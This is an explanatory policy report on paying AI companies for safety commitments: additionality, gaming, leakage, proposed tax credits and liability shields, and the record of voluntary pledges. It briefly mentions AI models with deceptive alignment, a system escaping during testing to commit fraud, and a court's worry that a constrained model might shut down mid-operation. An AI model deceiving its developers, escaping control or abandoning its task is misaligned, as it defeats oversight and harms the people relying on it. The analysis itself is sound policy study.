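# Paying AI Companies for Safety Commitments: Additionality and Gaming

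## What does it mean to pay for a safety commitment?

A payment for a safety commitment is a reward that a government gives an artificial intelligence (AI) company for doing safety work, or accepting limits, that no law requires. The reward may be money, usually through the tax system, or it may be a government contract, a faster permit for a data centre or protection from certain lawsuits. In return, the company might spend more on safety research, let outsiders test its systems, or hold back a product. Governments have made similar deals in environmental policy for decades, paying landholders to leave forests standing and power companies to build wind farms. Those deals have repeatedly rewarded some recipients who would have acted anyway and others who did not do what the reward was for.

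### Why a company may do too little by itself

A company that sells an AI system keeps the revenue but bears only part of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of a system that lets people create intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. Economists call such harm an externality, and a company has the least reason to prevent it when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Lawsuits give companies some reason to prevent harm, because they want to avoid paying damages. But a company cannot pay more than it has, as an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out, so the victims bear any losses beyond that.

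Much of the benefit of safety research goes to people who did not pay for it. Rivals can copy a published technique, which is why *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats joint research on AI safety as essentially a public good. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a version of this problem formally. One provider of a language model sells access to several competing businesses. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety. Each business then bargains with it over the access fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to produce. A safer model saves the businesses money on accidents, but the provider recovers only the part of that saving that it can win in the bargaining, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The businesses, however, generally invest more than the level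 that would maximise their industry's profit. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice but not catastrophic risks, so it is only indirect evidence about the dangers that most worry governments.

Competition adds to the pressure. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled a race to build AI that matches people across most mental work, in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable models said that no company can easily slow down alone. The race model also gives a reason to reward restraint. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer work,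 its competitors should slow down too. Rewarding one company might therefore make the others more cautious, but only if they believe its commitment.

The reward has to more than cover what the company would lose by making the commitment. Suppose a programme of safety tests costs a company $10m, is worth $6m to the company in avoided accidents and reputation, and is worth $20m to the public. The company will not run the programme because it would lose $4m, even though the company and the public together would gain $16m. A reward of slightly more than $4m changes the decision.

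A legal requirement would also change a company's behavior, at less cost to the treasury. The case for paying is partly political. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue in *Racing to Safety* that rules forcing American companies to bear these risks are largely unavailable because policymakers think they would hold back only American firms. Tax incentives, they argue, can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable. Haykel makes a similar case in *AI Security Tax Incentives* for a credit that would give developers part of the public's gain.

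### Spending, procedure and abstention

What the state gets for its money can be spending, procedure or abstention, and an inspector faces a different task with each.

Spending mainly means spending on safety research. It leaves invoices, payrolls and records of computer use, so an auditor can usually confirm that the money was spent. Deciding which research counts is harder. Haykel's list of qualifying research ranges from protection against attacks to fairness and human-AI collaboration, and much ordinary product work would fit on it. A company could therefore qualify by relabelling existing or unrelated spending as safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among uses and that an independent auditor verify the figures. This would give the auditor better evidence than a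 project title, but someone would still have to decide which experiments belong in which category.

Procedural commitments cover tests, audits and published policies. The best-known example is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Many frameworks contain if-then commitments, such as tightening security and restricting access if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. Anyone can confirm in a few minutes that a framework exists, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have made few assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

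Abstention means not training, not releasing or not selling something. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an example that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in November 2026. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No government paid for this. A government that wanted to pay would have needed to know that Anthropic had not begun the run under another name or on rented machines, and that the run would otherwise have begun in November. The second condition would be hard to check from outside, because an idle data centre looks the same whether the company chose to delay the run, fell behind schedule or lacked chips.

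Abstention is the hardest of the three to verify as a change, because the evidence is that something did not happen, and many things don't happen for reasons unrelated to any promise. Anthropic has said that an industry-wide pause would need a credible way to show that the laboratories had slowed, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, likewise called in Fortune (2026) for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

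The closest precedent is a type of conservation scheme called payments for ecosystem services, which pays landholders to leave trees uncut or plant new ones. Jack and Jayachandran (2019), in *Self-selection into payments for ecosystem services programs*, expect more wasted payments in schemes that reward people for not clearing forest than in schemes that reward planting. Where few people clear forest anyway, most of those who sign up are promising to do what they would have done without the money. A new plantation is probably due at least in part to the payment if few people in the area plant trees. They regard this as a difference of degree. The difference may well be larger for AI, because a company's restraint is harder to observe than a standing forest, which satellites can photograph.

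### Would it have happened anyway?

An action has *additionality* if it would not have happened without the payment. For example, a laboratory takes an additional step if it hires outside testers only because a tax credit covers their fee. The idea is older than the carbon markets that made the word familiar. Forest Research (2022), the British forestry research agency, takes its definition from the UK Treasury, which uses it for public projects in general.

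Judging additionality requires a *counterfactual baseline*, an estimate of what the company would have done without the reward. For a research credit, this might be a forecast that a laboratory would have spent $40m on safety next year anyway. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), in its *Definitions* (2024), adds that the estimate must hold all other factors constant. The Offset Guide's *What Makes a Higher-Quality Carbon Credit?* explains that the project should be compared with what would happen without the payment, though people often compare it with what would happen without the project. An AI company is safer if it tests its models than if it doesn't, but that difference doesn't show whether the reward caused the testing.

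An *inframarginal recipient* is one who would have done the rewarded thing without the reward. Anthropic would have been one if a government had offered a prize for a six-week delay that November. Companies can have their own reasons for restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how responsible practices attract recruits, which leads rivals who lose those recruits to take an interest in the practices. The law can also already require what a reward is meant to encourage. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks, so a reward for meeting them would buy nothing new from a covered company that obeys the statute.

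*Adverse selection* is the tendency of an offer to appeal most to those who need to change least to qualify. A credit for keeping a model's internal parameters private would appeal first to the companies that never publish them. Jack and Jayachandran illustrate this with imaginary landholders whose cost of conserving forest ranges from minus 5 to 10, where a negative cost means the owner prefers to keep the trees. If the scheme offers everyone 5, ten landholders enrol. Five of them would have kept their forest anyway, and they gain the most because they give up nothing in return.

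The state cannot simply ask applicants whether the money was decisive, because every applicant has a reason to say that it was and only the applicant knows the truth. The Offset Guide therefore recommends thinking of additionality as a risk, the chance that a project would have gone ahead anyway, even though a programme must still decide whether each project counts as additional.

### Did it happen at all?

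The second failure concerns the action itself. A *paper commitment* is a promise that meets the formal condition for a reward but changes nothing the company does, such as a safety framework with danger thresholds so high that no planned model will reach them. *Gaming* is the broader practice of meeting a measured condition in ways that don't serve its purpose. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss an agreement not to train models that predict text better than a set level, as measured by perplexity (higher perplexity means worse prediction). They object that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would keep nearly all its abilities but predict ordinary text poorly enough to stay within the limit. Even so, they consider a numerical limit harder to game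 than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

*Leakage* is the shift of a restricted activity to another place, company or unit that the condition does not cover. A developer might keep its promise not to train a large model in one country while an affiliate trains it in another. If a developer withholds a product, customers might buy a rival's instead, which ICVCM would class as market leakage. The activity can also continue at the same site. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) examines a proposed wait before a company may use a new model in its own research, and notes that the research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

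A safety commitment is worth paying for only if it is additional, meaning the company would not have acted without the payment, and real, meaning the company does what it promised. Suppose a company has run the same security test every year and now receives a credit for it. An auditor will find the test complete and the records in order, but the state has paid for something that would have happened anyway. Another company, which had never considered such a test, promises one because of the credit and then has a junior employee simply fill in the form. The promise is new, but the state gets no real test. Carbon markets treat these as separate questions. Offset programmes assume that reductions are "both real and additional", in the words of *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026), and ICVCM's *The Core Carbon Principles* list additionality separately from third-party verification.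 One scheme can have both problems. *How Effective Are Biodiversity Conservation Payments in Mexico?* describes communities in Chiapas where most of the enrolled forest would have survived without payment and some plots did not comply with the rules.

### The cost of one real change

Because a payment must survive both tests, the two shares multiply:

cost per additional unit = payment per unit ÷ (share additional × share actually carried out)

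Suppose the reward is $10m per commitment, 40% of commitments are additional, and companies carry out half of those. Of ten commitments, which cost $100m, four are additional and two of those are carried out. Each real change therefore costs $50m, or $10m ÷ (0.4 × 0.5). In Jack and Jayachandran's example every landholder complies, so the cost is 5 ÷ (0.5 × 1), or 10 for each additional plot.

The formula assumes that the two shares are independent, meaning that companies keep additional commitments as often as they keep the others. There is good reason to doubt this, because a company that would have acted anyway loses nothing by keeping its commitment, while one that has to give up something valuable is tempted to cheat. Suppose companies still carry out five of the ten commitments, but four of the five come from companies that would have acted anyway. The programme has then paid $100m for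 one real change. If all four additional commitments were among the five, each would have cost $25m. Calculating the cost of a real change therefore requires the share of additional commitments that companies carry out, which programmes seldom publish.

A high compliance rate can be a bad sign. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Redesigning Payments for Ecosystem Services in Mexico to Increase Cost-Effectiveness* describes a trial in which landholders who had to enrol all their forest complied less often than those on the standard contract (71% against 94%). The stricter contract was still 4.6 times as cost-effective, because it required more conservation that landholders would not otherwise have done.

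The formula is also based on the state paying whether or not the company keeps its commitment. A clawback is a rule that makes a recipient repay the reward if it breaks the commitment. With a perfect clawback, the state would pay for only five of the ten commitments, and the cost would fall from $50m to $25m. A clawback can't recover money paid to inframarginal recipients, because they kept their promises. Leakage raises the cost. If a fifth of the restrained activity reappears elsewhere, $50m becomes $62.5m.

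These are costs to the public budget. Jack and Jayachandran point out that paying someone who would have acted anyway is a pure transfer, in which the recipient gains exactly what the taxpayer loses. That is more reassuring when the recipient is a poor farmer than when it is an AI company. Some rewards don't come out of the budget. If a state offers protection from lawsuits, the people who can no longer sue bear part of the burden.

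### Offsets, ratings and conditional credits

Three older kinds of reward raise the same difficulties and have a longer record.

A carbon offset lets one party compensate for its greenhouse gas emissions by paying another to emit less or to remove gas from the air. Each carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and a programme calculates the number of credits from the difference between a project's emissions and its baseline, adjusted for leakage. The buyer is paying for a difference between what happened and what would have happened, as a state would be if it paid an AI company not to train a model. If the project was not additional, the buyer has kept emitting without offsetting anything, and the climate is worse off than if the buyer had cut its own emissions. A government would be in a similar position if it relaxed its legal hold on an AI company in return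 for an empty promise.

ESG ratings are scores that private agencies give companies for their environmental conduct, social conduct and governance (how well they are run). The agencies rely heavily on companies' own disclosures, and investors use the scores to help decide which shares to hold. Companies usually aren't paid directly for a good score, but it gives them easier access to capital and a better reputation. An AI company would face much the same incentives if a contract or legal protection depended on an outside body's safety grade. It could raise the grade by becoming safer or, at lower cost, by writing better policies.

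A conditional tax credit reduces a company's tax bill if the company does something specified, such as building a solar plant or spending on research. It is the closest comparison to the AI case, because several AI proposals are tax credits. The tax authority can check what a company spent but not whether it would have spent the money anyway, so Bistline (2024) had to estimate how much investment in clean electricity would have gone ahead without American tax credits. Some governments use an incremental credit, which pays only for spending above a set base, such as the average of earlier years. Haykel's proposal has a related rule: a developer qualifies only if its safety spending exceeds the previous year's. The previous year's spending is a poor baseline in an industry growing this fast, though it is easy to look up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the cost of developing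 the leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A developer whose safety budget grew much more slowly than that would still qualify without changing its plans.

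## Which rewards for AI safety have been proposed or adopted?

Most rewards for AI safety are still proposals, and most of these are American. They would offer companies lower taxes, government contracts, faster data centre construction or protection from lawsuits. The few rewards that have become law are milder. South Korea favours assessed products when public bodies buy AI, and the European Union makes compliance simpler for companies that sign a code of practice.

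### Tax credits

The most detailed tax proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In March 2025 the group began urging Republicans in Congress to include a safety credit in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress passed the package in July without the credit.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page outline, proposes a tax credit worth 25% of qualifying investments. The federal government would pay through lost tax revenue. The outline lists eight areas of qualifying research: governance, security, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment with human values, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on this research than in the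 previous year, publish the findings (with redactions where security requires them), and keep a public safety framework up to date. The credit would expire after ten years.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, would administer the credit and could consult technical agencies about definitions. Neither the outline nor Haykel's longer explanation calls for an independent audit. The longer explanation relies instead on publication, which would let outsiders read the papers and judge whether the credit was producing meaningful research. Publication would expose a company that had fabricated research projects, but not one that had claimed the credit for projects already under way, because a paper does not show whether it would have been written without the credit.

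The condition about safety frameworks is also weak. A company would have to maintain a framework, but neither document says that the company would have to follow it. The outline doesn't require the framework to include if-then commitments, whereas Haykel's version does. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had working frameworks in 2025, so the condition would have added nothing new at those three companies, though it might have led another developer to write a framework.

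The value of the 25% credit is unclear because Haykel's worked example exempts the credit amount from taxable income, which is worth much less than subtracting it from the tax bill. Developers that run at a loss have no tax bill to reduce, so Haykel suggests letting them receive the credit as a payment or transfer it to another company.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader use of the tax code. They would offer a credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and would recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. The 2025 draft, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, also included tax penalties that would escalate if a company did not comply. The published version presents only the first three mechanisms.

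Under recapture, the government would take back the benefits if a company's systems caused significant safety failures after it had received them, according to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft. A company that claimed the credit for ordinary product work would keep the money as long as it had no accident, while one that did all the research it had promised might lose the money if it later had an accident. The rule gives companies a useful reason to avoid harm but does little to check whether they did the work.

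The draft calls efforts that look like safety work but achieve little "safety-washing". Narotzki reports that Eyal and Arbel acknowledge that genuine work would be hard to tell from superficial work without agreed measures, and that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge. They would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as staff training, alignment research and tests against attack, and refine them as the field matures. An automatically generated summary of the draft on Arbel's website (2025) lists three safeguards: the IRS's experience in judging research claims, a duty to document safety work in detail, and the use of industry benchmarks.

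In a later essay, *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Arbel responds to the objection by arguing that laboratories already have every reason to invest in making their models more capable. It would therefore be irrational to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy to that purpose, especially given the risk to their reputation. This is a fair answer to the fear that the credit would pay for more powerful models, but not to the simpler worry about relabelling, which requires no elaborate scheme and no change in what anyone works on.

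Both versions of the framework draw on the US tax credit for research into rare diseases, created in 1983. Arbel points out that drug companies at the time were not short of money. The credit changed where they spent the next dollar, and hundreds of new drugs for rare diseases followed. A safety credit could work similarly inside a rich AI company, by helping the safety team compete for staff and computing power. The comparison has a weakness, which Narotzki says the draft itself recognises. Drug research ends with a regulator deciding whether to approve the drug, but no agency certifies that a piece of alignment research has succeeded.

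The incentive for buyers is meant to supply such a test. In Arbel's example, a business choosing between two AI providers would get a tax credit of, say, 10% on everything it uses if it picks the certified one. Certification would cover such things as resistance to attack, safeguards against misuse and resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The credit would also influence foreign developers that sell to American customers, as tax advantages for efficient appliances once influenced manufacturers in Korea and Japan. But nobody can measure deceptive alignment the way an inspector can measure a refrigerator's electricity use. Arbel accepts that a full set of criteria may not exist yet and would begin with common-sense requirements, updated once or twice a year. If every leading provider met these requirements, the credit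 would only subsidise the use of AI.

American companies can already claim a tax credit for research of any kind. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise one of the credit's rules on computing, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) defends the request. A more generous general credit would lower the cost of both safety research and research that makes models more powerful. A credit aimed at safety is still hypothetical. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* asks whether either country will reward companies that pass an independent security audit before 2029.

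### Contracts and prestige

Arbel uses the term "catalytic regulation" for policies that steer the market towards safety with rewards, rather than the mandates and penalties of ordinary regulation. Besides tax credits, Arbel proposes an AI Safety Charter for companies that show leadership in safety. Members would receive priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. The public would pay indirectly, for example if an agency chose a member's product over a cheaper one. The scheme's value depends on how companies would have to prove their leadership, which Arbel does not specify. If membership required only what the largest companies already do, they would all join without changing their behavior.

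The essay also proposes a presidential medal for about three organisations a year and a public leaderboard of laboratories that solve recognised safety problems. Medal winners would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. Arbel argues that prestige is harder to game than a tax credit, because a laboratory cannot keep faking the technical achievements that a leaderboard measures. But Arbel also says that safety benchmarks correlate heavily with general capability. The laboratory with the strongest model could therefore lead the leaderboard without faking anything or doing any extra safety work.

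Arbel also suggests having rivals, rather than the government, pay the reward. A laboratory that invented a safety technique could patent it, but would have to license it to everyone on fair terms for a modest royalty. The laboratory would earn money when competitors found the technique useful enough to adopt, which is a better sign of real work than spending listed in a budget.

South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, directs public bodies to favor some suppliers when they want to use "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. They are to give priority to certified products and to products whose effects on people's rights the supplier has assessed. Under the act, companies only have to make an effort to carry out that assessment, so the preference rewards a step that many could otherwise skip. A public buyer can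 check that the assessment exists more easily than whether it led the supplier to change the product.

A government that buys AI can also punish restraint. Anthropic signed a $200m contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was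 a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts have split. According to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026), a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation". The judge also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. *The D.C. Circuit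 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

The dispute shows, as Arbel argues, that federal purchasing matters even to the leading laboratories, but here the government used its purchasing power against a safety limit. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, many times the value of the original contract. A company that expects such treatment would make a similar promise only for a very large reward, or with a guarantee that one department would not penalise what another had paid for.

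Anthropic kept its restrictions when they were expensive, so it would almost certainly have kept them without a reward, and paying it to do so would not have been additional. A payment could have made a difference only at a company prepared to accept the Pentagon's terms.

### Land, power and permits

The Institute for Progress (2025), an American think tank, proposed that the federal government help companies build data centres faster if they improve their security. In "Special Compute Zones", groups of data centres with a capacity of at least five gigawatts would receive quicker environmental permits, priority for scarce equipment such as turbines and transformers, and help with financing new power plants. In return, AI and computing companies would have to protect their models well enough to withstand theft or sabotage by foreign governments. Faster construction could be worth more to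 a company than a tax credit, because the largest AI data centres need as much electricity as several nuclear power stations produce, and a developer may wait years for permits and grid connections.

The Institute argues for paying because no developer can afford this level of protection alone. A company that defended itself against China's best hackers would fall behind rivals that had spent the money and time on their models. If the protection came with a faster data centre, it would no longer put the company at a disadvantage. Such spending has a good chance of being additional, because it goes well beyond what companies need to satisfy ordinary customers.

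Companies could show compliance more easily than under the tax proposals, because the Institute names existing government standards for cybersecurity, cloud services and encryption, which assessors already know how to apply. The Institute acknowledges that these standards were not written for AI data centres and do not fully protect against the most capable attackers, so it wants government experts to help with design, staff screening and test attacks. The conditions cover only security, so a company could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model to the public.

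The United States had adopted a scheme of this kind two months earlier, in January 2025, when President Biden signed an executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. It told the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for very large AI data centres. The companies would pay for construction, arrange enough clean power and meet security requirements. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and issued another to speed up permits for large data centres. Projects can qualify under the new order based on their cost or electricity use, without making a safety commitment.

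The change weakened any later bargain, because a company will not accept costly security rules in exchange for a fast permit it can get anyway. The Special Compute Zones would now have to offer something more, such as the power plants or the financing.

### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding companies with legal protection. A government commission would license several private bodies, now often called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each would publish its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to an annual audit and receive a certificate. While it held the certificate, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it for damages. For example, pensioners defrauded by someone using a certified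 developer's model could sue the fraudster but not the developer. A Californian bill, SB 813, follows a similar plan.

The protection Ball proposes would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Nor would it cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud by a system that escaped during testing. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. Ball also considers weaker versions, such as one that covers only incidents with less than $500m of property damage, or one in which courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise.

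The private body can withdraw a certificate from a developer that breaks the rules. The commission can also revoke the licence of a negligent body, and then all the developers that body certified lose their protection at once. Ball intends this second rule to stop companies from choosing the most lenient body, since a disaster caused by one client could end the protection of all the others. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants it used only for serious misconduct, so a lax body could keep its licence if none of its clients causes a disaster.

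Victims, rather than the treasury, would bear most of the cost of this reward. The protection is worth most to the developers most exposed to lawsuits, who may well be those whose models are easiest to misuse. This could help if the private standards forced them to improve. But if the standards merely described current practice, the riskiest companies would receive the largest reward without having to change anything.

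The European Union offers a smaller legal advantage. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, and the European Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not protect a company from legal claims by people it has harmed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, so most of the pressure to reduce risks comes from the law, and the reward mainly influences how companies comply.

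### What the schemes pay for

Nearly all of these schemes reward spending or procedure. The clearest exception is the European code, whose signatories commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable, under criteria they have largely set themselves. Ball's private bodies could also make developers hold back a dangerous model, but the proposal does not oblige the bodies to do so. One likely reason the other schemes do not reward withholding a model is that the developer would lose the revenue from it, and a reward worth a quarter of a research budget would rarely make up for that.

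| Scheme | Status | Spending | Procedure | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation | Proposal | Safety research above the previous year's level | Published findings and a safety framework | No |
| Research credit proposed by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel | Proposal | Safety research | Documentation of the work | No |
| Credit for buyers of safe AI | Proposal | No | Product certification | No |
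| AI Safety Charter and medal | Proposal | No | Evidence of leadership; published practices | No |
| South Korean purchasing preference | Law since January 2026 | No | Certification or impact assessment | No |
| Special Compute Zones | Proposal | Stronger security | Government security standards | No |
| US order on federal sites | Revoked July 2025 | Construction and clean power | Security requirements | No |
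| Protection from lawsuits, proposed by Ball | Proposal | No | Yearly audit by a private body | Only if the private body requires it |
| EU code of practice | In force | No | Risk assessment and reporting | If the company finds the risks unacceptable |

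## What do AI companies promise, and keep, without being paid?

A government that pays for safety needs to know what it would get without paying. Since 2023, AI companies have made many safety promises without payment, some to governments and others in their own published policies. Their record of keeping these promises is mixed, and it is often hard to tell whether a promise changed what a company did.

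### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The government attached no penalties and set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

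Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section puts this average at 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

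These scores measure disclosure. A company that guards its weights closely but publishes nothing about its methods scores zero, perhaps with good reason, since describing the defences could help an attacker. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a low score is weak evidence that a company broke its promise.

A high score can also reflect little extra effort. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%, partly because those that make no image or audio models met the indicators automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company that wants customers will advertise its product. All 16 also earned a point for joining a forum that shares information, because they all belonged to the same government consortium.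 A reward for any of these steps would have gone mostly or entirely to companies that would have qualified anyway.

The indicators that few companies met would be better candidates for a reward. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, which let a federal institute test their models directly. Only their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments. Only Anthropic reported a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Other companies may have done some of this privately, but a reward would at least have encouraged them to disclose it.

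The July commitments also left a gap because they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that never overtook the leaders could argue that it had promised nothing. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than each company's own best model.

The scores don't show whether the pledge changed any company's behavior. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups were scored more than 15 months after signing, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this was adverse selection in a scheme that offered only good publicity. The White House did not ask companies to report on their progress, but the researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments,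 partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not otherwise have done.

### What the safety frameworks contain

Companies wrote the next set of promises themselves. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since published similar ones, most of them after the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul.

In December 2025 researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds risks, measures them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising in a field this young, since airlines and nuclear operators have had decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion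 would score 54%, three times the median. A government could pay companies to close that gap and be fairly confident that this was feasible.

The researchers also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. That is a serious problem for any reward that depends on following a framework, because an auditor can't report a breach of a promise to take "appropriate" measures unless someone has defined what is appropriate.

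The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Four companies' grades had fallen since the previous edition, and only Meta's had risen. The grades suggest that unpaid effort varies greatly between companies, but they would make a poor basis for payment because each expert chose how to weight the evidence.

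The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled the most expensive promise in their frameworks, which was to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit. Some now make pausing depend on what their competitors do. Over the same period, though, these four companies and xAI published more detailed frameworks.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

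OpenAI's best-known safety promise was to give computing power to Superalignment, a team it created in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

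Even on a generous reading, the pledge was smaller than it sounded. It applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not to what it would buy later. If a company pledges 20 of its 100 units and has 1,000 units two years later, the pledge covers only 2% of the total. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year and still said, correctly, that three years remained.

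Spending is normally the easiest commitment to check, but here outsiders had to rely on former employees and anonymous sources because OpenAI did not publish the figures. A government paying for the same promise would have needed a set amount of spending for each year, access to the company's records of computer use, and a rule for what happens if the company closes the team.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

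Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise that could have cost the company much more. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of danger without adequate protections in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its plan had relied on governments and other companies joining in as the dangers became clear. But tests had been too ambiguous to persuade them, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections the policy would eventually require might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, said that nobody could yet secure model weights against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have redefined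 the higher protections to make them easy to achieve, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also argued that less responsible developers might take the lead if it stopped while others continued. They published their analysis on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but the views are their own. Under the new version of the policy, Anthropic keeps its existing protections whatever its rivals do, while the more demanding ones have become recommendations for the whole industry. The company also publishes safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

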